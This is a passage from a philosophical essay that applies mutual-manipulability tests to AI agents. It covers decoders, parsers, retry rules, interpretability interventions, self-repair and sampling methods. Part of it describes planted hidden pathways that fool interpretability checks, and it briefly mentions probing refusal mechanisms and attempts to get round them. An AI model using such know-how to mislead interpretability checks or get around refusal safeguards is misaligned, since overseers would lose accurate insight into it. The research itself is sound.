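In *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, published four years before Craver and his colleagues published MIE, Baumgartner and Wilutzky argued that experiments like this one cannot settle where cognition ends. They first apply the incoherence objection to the original criterion. If the objection holds, the criterion leaves cognition with no components, in the brain or outside it. Only someone who denies that physical parts make up cognition could welcome that result.

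They then try a repair, which they call MM*. It uses Woodward's relaxed interventions, which may change a whole and its parts together. They argue that MM* presupposes the boundary it should find:

1. Suppose someone believes that eye movements are part of matching the blocks. Fixing the gaze then changes the matching and one of its parts together. MM* allows this, and the slower performance counts as evidence that the eye movements are a component.
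2. Suppose someone else believes that the matching happens entirely in the brain. Fixing the gaze then changes something outside the process, which in turn affects the process. The slower performance is evidence of an ordinary cause.
3. Both people have the same data. To decide which of them has described the experiment correctly, we would need to know whether eye movements are part of the matching, and that was the question.

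Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can show that something is not a constituent of a cognitive process, but can never show that it is one. In their view, people have to draw the boundary of the process on other grounds, such as simplicity and explanatory power.

Gillett and colleagues answer by replacing MM* with MIE. The experimenter now changes only the input or the eye movements, so both sides can describe the experiment in the same way. They also treat the test as a source of evidence about what is a component, rather than as a definition of one. They concede that Kaplan was wrong to omit the requirement that a component be part of the process, but they deny that restoring it begs the question, since many parts of a process are not components.

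This reply removes the circle in MM*, but we still have to choose the end points. Baumgartner and Wilutzky point out in a footnote that, under Craver's criterion, we first get a mechanism's boundaries from the definition of the phenomenon and only then identify the components inside them. Someone who believes that cognition stays in the brain can accept every result of the block experiment and still say that the cognitive process ends when the brain sends a command to the eyes. Similarly, someone can accept that an AI agent's decoder lies between the prompt and the answer but insist that reasoning happens only within each pass. No experiment can refute this, because it amounts to choosing a different phenomenon. We can still ask whether that choice helps explain what people wanted to understand.

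Krickel argues that excluding the eye movements has odd consequences. Either the copying stops whenever the eyes move and then resumes, or it continues somewhere else while they move. The first option requires eye movements to have sharp beginnings and ends, which they lack, and it ignores the brain activity that occurs during them. The only argument she can think of for the second is to insist that cognition happens in the brain, which is the claim in dispute.

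Her argument is weaker for software. In a simple agent, the network and the decoder strictly alternate, so it is not odd to say that reasoning happens in short bursts with bookkeeping in between. The better reason to include the decoder is that each burst starts from a token the decoder selected. Kirchhoff's *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* (2017) goes further and treats continuous two-way causation as a form of constitution, though it is doubtful whether strict alternation counts as continuous.

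### Legs in the maze

Krickel accepts Kaplan's starting point but thinks his test counts too many things as parts of a mechanism. To find the exit of a maze, a person has to remember the way and walk. Holding the person's legs still prevents them from getting out, and changing the maze changes how the legs move. Leg movements therefore pass the mutual manipulability test for the maze task. By the same reasoning, arm movements pass for copying blocks and lip movements pass for speaking. Nobody in the debate thinks such cases show that cognition extends beyond the brain. Krickel calls this problem the challenge of trivial extendedness.

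Kaplan dismissed the arm movements as background conditions. Krickel disagrees, because nudging someone's arm just before it puts down a block changes the copy in a particular way. In her view, the arms are components of the mechanism for copying blocks, but only because this version of the task involves moving things. She wants to separate them from the components that belong to the mechanism because the task requires cognition.

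Her solution starts from the reason for doing such experiments. Psychologists rarely care about coloured blocks for their own sake. They use the task to study a general capacity, such as working memory, which Krickel describes by its input and output: a person receives some information and recalls it a short time later. Each experiment has to turn that description into something concrete, such as seeing a pattern on a screen and rebuilding it with a mouse. Psychologists call this an operationalisation of the capacity. She then defines two kinds of component:

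- A component of a behaviour is behaviour specific if and only if it is a component under some but not all operationalisations of the capacity's inputs and outputs.
- A component of a behaviour is behaviour unspecific if and only if it is a component under all of them.

A cognitive constituent, in her sense, must be part of the behaviour in space and time, mutually manipulable with it, and behaviour unspecific. She calls the remaining components the constitutive background.

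Arm movements belong to this background. Instead of moving the blocks, people could say where each one should go while a speech-recognition program builds the copy. They would still use working memory, but not their arms. Krickel leaves open whether eye movements also belong to the background. People who copied a pattern by touch while blindfolded would presumably not look back and forth, but she does not know whether they could do the task.

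Gillett and colleagues are more confident and think eye movements plausibly qualify under every operationalisation. That is hard to reconcile with Krickel's description of working memory as receiving information and recalling it a short time later, which also fits someone who hears a phone number and repeats it with closed eyes. If repeating the number this way counts as a version of the task, looking back at a model is behaviour specific.

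Krickel's best example is gesturing while solving spatial problems. People gesture on the phone and in the dark, when nobody can see them. They gesture more when a task is harder, and they solve fewer problems when forbidden to gesture. Researchers have observed such gestures in tasks about rotating objects, learning routes and turning gears. These findings don't prove that gesturing is a cognitive constituent, because gestures would have to occur in every version. One version without a component is enough to put it in the background, while showing that it is a constituent takes a long series of experiments. Krickel accepts this imbalance, which also applies to brain regions.

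She restricts the comparison to one type of subject, since a person with a memory chip in the brain might remember things by a different mechanism from everyone else. She also limits each verdict to one capacity, so gesturing could be a cognitive constituent of spatial problem-solving but not of social communication.

### A decoder, a parser and a loop

Krickel developed her condition for human behaviour, so applying it to control code goes beyond her claims. Applying it also presupposes that the code has passed the manipulation tests. Suppose it has, and that the capacity is solving arithmetic problems, with a problem as input and its solution as output.

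One version of this task needs no decoder. An experimenter can add four possible answers to the prompt, labelled A to D, run the network once and compare the probabilities of the four letters, so no code has to choose a token. If this counts as solving the problem, the decoder is behaviour specific, like the arms in the block experiment.

Some problems, however, are too hard for the network to solve in one pass, so it has to write out intermediate steps. Each step has to become a definite token before the next pass can use it. If the capacity is solving problems by means of a written trace, every version of that capacity needs something that chooses tokens, so the decoder is behaviour unspecific. But a particular way of choosing them, such as drawing at random, would be behaviour unspecific only if the comparison were limited to agents that use it.

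A tool-call parser is the part of the orchestration loop that recognises a tool call in the network's output and turns it into a command. In the example, it found the Python program and passed it to the interpreter. If the experimenter removes the interpreter, the agent can still multiply 8 × 9 × 5 × 7 in its text without using the parser. So the parser is behaviour specific for the capacity to solve arithmetic problems. It would be behaviour unspecific for the capacity to solve problems with tools, if the agent can reach its tools only through the parser.

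The loop in the example also contains the divisibility check. If the problem were 17 × 23, the check would reject the correct answer, 391, because 391 is odd. Any version of the task with a different kind of problem has to omit the check, so the check is behaviour specific. We could avoid this result by redefining the capacity as finding common multiples of the numbers from 1 to 10 under a divisibility check. But that definition describes the program, and nobody would have thought such a capacity worth explaining before reading the code.

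All three verdicts depend on how broadly we describe the capacity. Krickel raises the same problem when she warns that "thinking" covers too many different abilities to have a common mechanism. A broad description can exclude parts of the network as well as control code. If some part of the network only reads digits, for example, it isn't used when the numbers in a problem are written as words. To compare the two fairly, we have to apply the same standard to the network's parts before we exclude a decoder for being replaceable.

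Krickel's condition also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. A parser can be a component of the mechanism by which an agent completes a task with tools, as the arms are components of the mechanism for copying blocks, but that doesn't show that parsing is a cognitive constituent of the agent's reasoning. MIE can support the claim about the mechanism, but the claim about reasoning needs her condition or something like it.

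### A rule for stating the phenomenon

Changing the phenomenon between experiments can make separate results look like support for one conclusion. Gillett and colleagues discuss fish that get extra thrust from vortices, swirls in the water around them. The question is whether the vortices are components of the mechanism for swimming, and the stated phenomenon is the fish's speed. In the top-down experiments, researchers filmed swimming fish and measured the vortices they left behind. In the bottom-up experiment, researchers created vortices artificially, and the fish did not speed up but kept their swimming stable with less muscle activity.

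Gillett and colleagues accept this as a bottom-up experiment that is "slightly different in form". But the experiment showed a change in effort, and the phenomenon being explained was speed. It would be good evidence about a mechanism for swimming economically if the top-down experiments had also measured effort.

The same thing could easily happen with an agent. A retry rule might raise the number of correct answers, make the record of the run longer and leave the network's response to any given text unchanged. A tester who chose the output after seeing these results could report almost any verdict. Before running an experiment, the tester should therefore complete this sentence:

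> In this agent, under these conditions, the process starts when ___ happens and ends when ___ happens.

The completed sentence should meet four requirements:

- It does not mention the candidate. "The process ends when an answer passes the check" already makes the check part of the process.
- Its end points matter for some reason other than where the candidate begins or ends. A user cares about receiving an answer, whether or not there is a decoder.
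- People who disagree about the candidate can still agree that the process is an example of reasoning, as both sides did with block copying.
- It stays the same in every experiment, along with the way of measuring the output.

A test of the retry logic in the example could use a process that starts when the user submits the problem and ends when the user receives a number. The conditions would fix the model, the prompt, the tool and the decoder settings, but not the number of attempts, because the retry logic controls that. A test of the decoder needs only a shorter process, from the completed prompt to the end of the answer in a single attempt. Interpretability researchers often have good reasons to stop at the next-token distribution instead. If they do, their choice of phenomenon excludes the decoder from the mechanism, so they should not report its absence as a finding.

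## Interventions inside the network

Interpretability researchers run much the same experiments as the neuroscientists whose practice Craver described. They record activity in one part of a network while it processes a prompt, suppress or stimulate that part, and observe how the output changes. Their results are probably the best evidence so far that particular parts of an AI system are components of its reasoning, so they are a fair standard for the evidence needed to count a decoder or a retry rule as a component too.

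### Recording, ablation, patching and steering

For each token in a prompt, a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers transform the information at a single position. A candidate component can be a layer, an attention head, an artificial neuron or a direction, which is a pattern across many activations that may be strong, weak or absent. Researchers often prefer directions because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things.

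Suppose a network is given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and its most likely next token is "Austin". Researchers have four techniques for testing whether the process from the prompt to the next-token distribution includes an intermediate step that represents Texas.

The simplest test is to record the activations and check whether a pattern associated with Texas appears before the output. This is CR2*, the top-down experiment in matched interlevel experiments (MIE).

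Ablation removes an activation by replacing it with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated prompt. If the network then stops outputting "Austin", the result meets CR1i, the inhibitory condition.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher runs the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same point in the Dallas run. If the output changes to "Sacramento", the experiment meets CR1i, because the patch removed the Texas activity. It also meets the excitatory condition, CR1e, because the patch produced California activity that led to the matching output.

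Steering adds a direction v to an activation h, multiplied by a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h → h + αv

A positive α tests CR1e. A negative α tests CR1i, although a large one reverses the activity instead of merely removing it.

Excitatory experiments can stimulate a neuron in a resting worm, but a network has no activations until it receives an input. The California pattern leads to "Sacramento" only because the rest of the prompt asks for a capital. The pattern can still be a component, since a component need not produce the effect alone, but the result holds only for prompts that ask for a capital.

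### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a more readable replacement model, in which 30 million "features" stand in for the original's MLP neurons. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others and found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, with a shortcut alongside it.

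The trace described the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it output something other than a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with the Oakland prompt, and the model output "Sacramento".

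These results bear on all three experimental conditions if we take the candidate to be the network's representation of the state, which can have the value Texas or California. The last result is especially informative because damage to almost any large part of a network could stop it from outputting "Austin", but very few changes would make it output the capital of the state the researchers had substituted.

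The example is weaker evidence about models in general. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Their method guarantees certain effects of one feature on another, so some of their checks could not have failed. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output, and the bottom-up conditions of MIE also concern the output.

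Their second example covers more than one pass through the network. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both and activated a feature for "green", the likely last word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some of the features.

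The process runs from the first line of the couplet to the end of the second, and the decoder selects a token after every pass through the network. The interventions changed only the network's activations, so they could not show whether the decoder contributed anything to the process.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), tests the same kind of two-step reasoning on many more prompts. One is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

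The researchers looked for such unspoken words with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation in layer ℓ, at token position t, changes the last layer's activations at that position and at later positions t′. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Combining J_ℓ with the network's final step, which turns activations into token scores, gives one direction for each vocabulary token. Moving activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" now or later.

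They first confirmed that "spider" showed up in the middle layers, which is a CR2* result. They then measured how strongly the activation h pointed along the spider direction (c_spider) and the ant direction (c_ant), and exchanged the two amounts:

h → h + (c_ant − c_spider) v_spider + (c_spider − c_ant) v_ant

Everything else in the activation stayed the same, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test on 50 two-step prompts, the unspoken concept was replaced with a random one from the same category. The top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

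Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, at the median, than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the network uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the spider direction partly encoded the answer "8", and the concept swap worked only by exchanging one answer for another, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also represented each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split this average into a part in the lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of trials over 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also held the concept's lens directions at their original values, the figure for the remainder fell to 6%, so most of the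 remainder's influence had passed through the lens directions.

A broader ablation removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a band of layers, but spared those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgments and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected, so the ablation had not impaired the model in general.

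One experiment shows why recording activity is not enough to identify a component. Sonnet 4.5 read short passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and performed different tasks with them. The Spanish direction was active about equally often in all the tasks. Replacing it with the French direction changed the model's answer when it had to name the language. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. For that task, the Spanish direction passes CR2* but fails the bottom-up test, like the changes in blood flow that accompany a mental task. The same activity can therefore be a component of one phenomenon without evidence that it is a component of another, even within a single network.

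### Steering a model to backtrack

Many reasoning models sometimes abandon one approach mid-trace and try another, which researchers call backtracking. It is the closest thing inside a network to retry logic, which does something similar between attempts. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) studies backtracking in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers found a direction for backtracking in the models' activations, added it in some runs and subtracted it in others, and compared the resulting traces with the originals. They report that adding such directions can make a model backtrack more.

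*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes how to compute a direction of this kind. The researchers generated traces with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had another model, GPT-4o, label the sentences that backtrack. They then compared average activations at chosen positions in the text:

v = (average where backtracking occurs) − (average over all traces)

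Computing v involves recording activations during reasoning, but v is not a successful CR2* result on its own, because the averages of almost any two sets of activations differ somewhere. The direction is interesting only if adding it produces backtracking, which meets CR1e, and subtracting it prevents backtracking that would otherwise have occurred, which meets CR1i.

### When other layers compensate

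An ablation can have little effect even if the ablated part normally does important work. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed individual attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and can encourage the network to develop backups.

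*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for single attention heads. Suppose a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the correct token, but replacing the head's output lowers the score by only 0.5. The rest of the network has made up the other 1.5 points. The researchers ran this comparison on a million tokens of text with Pythia-1B, a small open model, and found such self-repair in many heads. It also occurred in models of other sizes and families, and even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or MLP layers to compensate for them. But the repair was imperfect, so ablation usually still had some effect on the score.

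Compensation makes a component look less important than it is. A failed CR1i test on an attention head is therefore weak evidence that the head is irrelevant, as it is for a single kidney. Swaps are less vulnerable to this problem, because there is no particular reason to expect a backup that restores "Austin" after an ablation to produce "Sacramento" after a swap.

### Activations the network never produces

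Matching requires the activity an experimenter produces to resemble the activity that occurs naturally, and in experiments on networks this resemblance is often doubtful. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, they applied six times the activation that the synonym features had on a natural prompt, which they call an "unnatural strength". The intervention became effective only at about four times the natural value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites the same group for multiplying feature values by up to 15.

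Patching can cause a mismatch between altered and natural activations even if every number comes from a natural run. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose that all natural activations consist of two numbers and lie within a circle of radius r centred on (0, 0). One run gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the circle. A researcher who takes the first number from the first run and the second from the other gets (r, r), which never occurs naturally because it is about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues also examined three common intervention methods in real models, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

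Such a difference is harmless if later layers ignore it. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding v to the activation h changes nothing as long as Wv = 0:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

An intervention that pushes activations out of their usual range is dangerous when it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that is inactive on natural inputs. The researcher may then get exactly the predicted output by a route that the network never normally uses.

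Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created hidden pathways on purpose to find out whether anyone could detect them. They planted extra units in four language models and tested them on two grammatical tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". Each unit stays at zero until the activity x along some direction u exceeds a threshold b:

a = max(0, u · x − b)

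They set b slightly above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so the models answered every prompt as before, but an intervention could activate the planted units. They then switched the units off again to find which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

Checking how far an altered activation lies from natural ones was not an effective safeguard on the pronoun task. Two standard measures of this distance were worse than chance at identifying the successes that came from a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the sound ones. This is a problem for Matching, which compares only the activity of the candidate part, because that part may look normal while something later in the process does not.

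Liu and Chen's test forces later neurons back into their natural ranges and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, a case they describe as unsolved.

They also tested a popular method that searches for the direction whose replacement best produces a predicted output. When the models contained the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of the method's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. The method can therefore find interventions that work for the wrong reason.

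In unmodified models, the danger seems to vary. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models showed signs of depending on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. The spider swap should be less prone to this problem than such searches, because the researchers computed its directions from general text and did not tune them to produce the answer "6".

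### A component or the whole mechanism

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which rises from correlations to the effects of interventions and then to what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

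- If activations in some layer predict refusal, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, we can conclude that the intervention works under the tested conditions. We cannot conclude that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new attempts to get round it.
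- If the model complied with a particular harmful request, we can ask what change would have made it refuse. An answer applies to that run and does not automatically extend to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point about circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Ablating a circuit shows that the ablation has an effect, but several accounts of the mechanism may predict that effect.

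This criticism weakens claims about a whole mechanism more than claims about a component. MIE does not require a component to be the only one, so in the Dallas example both the path through Texas and the shortcut could belong to the mechanism. The limit to particular cases is also less of a problem for Craver and colleagues, whose account of causal betweenness is about particular events.

But the criticism also applies to the labels researchers give to components. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them. A direction labelled "France" might only represent something that helps with questions about capitals. The Anthropic researchers tested this by making the same kind of swap for different questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to match.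 Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, but a doubled swap is harder to defend under Matching.

### How the studies meet the four conditions

None of these studies set out to apply MIE, so the verdicts below are an application of Craver and colleagues' conditions to their results.

| Candidate component | CR2* (record) | CR1i (inhibit) | CR1e (drive) | Matching |
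|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state in the Dallas prompt | Met | Met | Met: "Sacramento" | Doubtful, because the suppression used negative multiples |
| The planned rhyme word | Met in about half of the poems | Met | Met in 70% of cases over 25 poems | Open |
| The unspoken concept in two-step questions | Met | Met | Met on 54–70% of trials | Partly met, because the swap reuses amounts from the same run |
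| The backtracking direction | Weak on its own | Tested by subtracting it | Tested by adding it | Depends on the strength |

The unspoken concept has the best support, but it may not fully satisfy Matching, because the "spider" direction may be stronger in a natural run than the "ant" direction ever gets. A researcher could check this by measuring the strength of the "ant" direction on prompts about ants. Liu and Chen's results suggest that the researcher would also have to check that the later layers behave normally after the swap. If it is uncertain whether even the best-supported component in a network fully satisfies Matching, it would be unfair to reject a decoder or a retry rule because of similar uncertainty.

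These components also matter less when a model writes out its steps. In the broad ablation of lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school maths problems when it reasoned in text than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers attribute this to the text holding intermediate results that the activations would otherwise have to carry. Those results can enter the text only as tokens, each of which the decoder chooses.

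## Testing the decoder

Engineers use the word "decoder" for three things, and the tests give different results for each. The first is choosing a token, which happens after every pass through the network. The second is the settings that govern the choice, such as the temperature. The third is the random seed, the starting number from which a program computes the random numbers it uses to draw tokens.

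| Part of the decoder | When it takes its value | What it affects | Does the prompt change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a token | After every pass | The next token, and so the rest of the trace | Yes |
| Settings | Before the run | How strongly the choice favours likely tokens | No |
| Random seed | Before the run | Which of the likely tokens a draw picks | No |

The phenomenon here is producing a reasoning trace and its answer in a single attempt. Suppose that the agent looking for the smallest number divisible by every integer from 1 to 10 has no Python interpreter and does its multiplication in the text it generates, so that the orchestration loop is not involved.

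### From scores to a token

The network gives every token i a score zᵢ. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, after dividing each of them by the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
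| C | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Many decoders also have a cut-off called top-p. The software goes down the list from the most likely token, stops once the probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.95, it keeps token C at T = 1, because A and B add up to only 0.92. At T = 0.5, A and B add up to 0.99, so it discards C.

To draw a token, the software takes a random number between 0 and 1. The ranges here ignore the cut-off. At T = 1, numbers up to 0.57 select A, numbers from 0.57 to 0.92 select B, and the rest select C, so a random number of 0.6 selects B. At T = 0.5, the same number selects A, because A's range extends to 0.72. A greedy decoder always takes the token with the highest score, without drawing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers both cases with one decoding function, which either takes the maximum or draws at random.

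The settings hardly matter when the network gives one token nearly all the probability. If the scores are 8, 1 and 0, the first token has a probability of 0.999 at T = 1 and even more at T = 0.5. Which token the decoder picks can still matter a great deal. After "8 × 9 × 5 ×", the network may give "7" nearly all the probability at any ordinary temperature, but a decoder that somehow wrote "6" would probably ruin the answer.

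### Recording the choices

CR2*, the top-down condition of matched interlevel experiments (MIE), requires the experimenter to start the process and detect the candidate's activity before the output. A decoder's activity seems easy to detect, since the finished trace records all its choices. But the prompt must also cause that activity. Otherwise the computer's clock would pass the test too, since it ticks during every run.

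Craver and colleagues treat runs without the input as the control for this kind of experiment. Here the control could be a run with a different prompt, such as a request for the product of the numbers from 1 to 10, but the same settings and sequence of random numbers. The network then computes different probabilities and the decoder chooses different tokens, so the act of choosing passes CR2*.

The seed fails. It affects the trace, but the prompt doesn't affect the seed, so the seed doesn't lie between the prompt and the answer. It is a second cause that enters the process from outside. The settings also fail, but they resemble the bearing shell in a bicycle, a stable structure that Craver and his co-authors count as a component anyway. Whether fixed settings can be components depends on how we treat standing conditions.

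A greedy decoder always picks the token with the highest score, so in a sense it only passes on what the network has already settled. But a part can be a component of a mechanism even if it only relays a signal. Several of the neurons that connect a touch on a worm's head to its muscles do little more than that, and they are components of the mechanism for backing up. A relay contributes less to an explanation than a part that transforms its input, but it is still on the path from input to output.

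### Why replacing the decoder tells us more than removing it

One way to apply the inhibitory condition, CR1i, is to remove the decoder. Without a chosen token, the next pass has no new input, and the process stops after a single set of probabilities. This changes the output, but so would cutting the power. Changing how the decoder chooses tokens is a more informative test.

The mildest replacement uses greedy choice instead of random draws. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares the two in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, on problems from AIME, an American competition for school students. On 30 problems from 2025, greedy choice solved 13.33%, and draws at a temperature of 0.6 solved 9.58% on average over eight seeds. On 90 older problems, the figures were 11.11% and 10.00%. Both differences amount to about one problem, so they are weak evidence that greedy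 choice is better. But CR1i concerns whether the output changes, and two decoders can have the same average score while producing different traces and solving different problems.

At the other extreme, a decoder could ignore the network's probabilities and pick any token in the vocabulary with equal chance. The trace would turn into gibberish almost at once. This would show that the choice has to depend on the probabilities, but random choice is so unlike the decoder's normal behavior that the experiment fails Matching, which requires the activity to be of the same kind and range in all the experiments.

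A third kind of replacement lets the network continue without choosing a token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, the network converts its last hidden state, the list of activations at the end of a pass, into scores for the tokens. Coconut instead feeds that hidden state back as the next input, in place of a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of Coconut in chess, describes the usual step as a collapse into one discrete word. A hidden state that skips this collapse could in principle represent several possible next steps at once.

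Soft Thinking, one of the methods that *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses for comparison, stays closer to ordinary decoding. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it as an input. Soft Thinking feeds in a mixture of embeddings weighted by the network's probabilities. For the three tokens above at T = 1, the mixture would be:

next input = 0.57 e_A + 0.35 e_B + 0.08 e_C

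Comparing a Coconut agent with the original agent changes both the network and the decoder, because Coconut requires special training that alters the network's weights. In the k-th stage of this training, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps of the reasoning. The comparison therefore does not show that reasoning survives when only the decoder is inhibited. CODI, a similar method described in *Thinking Without Words* (2026), also trains the network to compress its written reasoning. A Soft Thinking mixture can go into an unchanged network because it has the same form as an ordinary embedding. But a network that learned from text has only ever received one token at a time, so Matching is doubtful.

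These methods do bear on Krickel's distinction between components that a capacity needs in every version and behaviour-specific components, which only some versions need. If the capacity is solving problems in several passes, with or without a written trace, Coconut provides a version in which no code chooses the intermediate steps. The decoder is then behaviour specific, at least if we may compare networks with different weights. But Coconut still needs control code to carry the hidden state from one pass to the next and to switch between continuous thoughts and words, and a decoder still chooses the words of the final answer.

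### Higher scores from the same weights

Changing only how the software samples can make a base model, one with no further training in reasoning, much better at solving problems. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this on competition maths (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They compared their method, power sampling, with ordinary and low-temperature sampling from the same weights, and with copies of the models whose weights had been changed by reinforcement learning on maths problems.

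| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

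While a low temperature raises the probability of likely tokens one at a time, power sampling does this for whole traces. It is designed to pick each trace x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the network's probability of generating the whole trace and α is 4 in the main experiments.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose one opening word has a single possible continuation, and the two together have a probability of 0.44. Another opening has two possible continuations, each with a total probability of 0.28. Ordinary sampling picks the first opening 44% of the time. With α = 2, the two methods weigh the openings as follows:

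- Low temperature adds the continuations and then squares, giving 0.44² = 0.19 against 0.56² = 0.31. It picks the first opening 38% of the time.
- Power sampling squares each trace and then adds, giving 0.44² = 0.19 against 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16. It picks the first opening 55% of the time.

Power sampling thus favours an opening that leads to one very likely trace over one that leads to several less likely ones. Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible trace, so Karan and Du approximate the sampling. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random point, writes a new continuation from there, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. It repeats this revision step ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH500, this takes about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

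Because of these extra passes, power sampling changes more than the choice of a token and resembles retry logic inside a single trace. Low-temperature sampling is better evidence about the decoder because it still chooses once per pass. It raised the first model's MATH500 score by 19 points, and temperature can affect an answer only by affecting which tokens the decoder chooses. The result therefore supports counting the act of choosing as a component, though it doesn't show that the temperature is one too.

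Later results with power sampling are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a faster approximation that did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested the original method on AIME, where it solved 13.75% of the 2025 problems, about the same as greedy choice, and 10.00% of the older ones, slightly fewer than greedy choice. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. How much the sampling method matters depends on the model and the problems.

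It also depends on the position in the trace. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that power sampling differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few clustered points where the network is uncertain. Their version saves computation by skipping stretches where the next token is nearly certain.

### Forcing the model to go on

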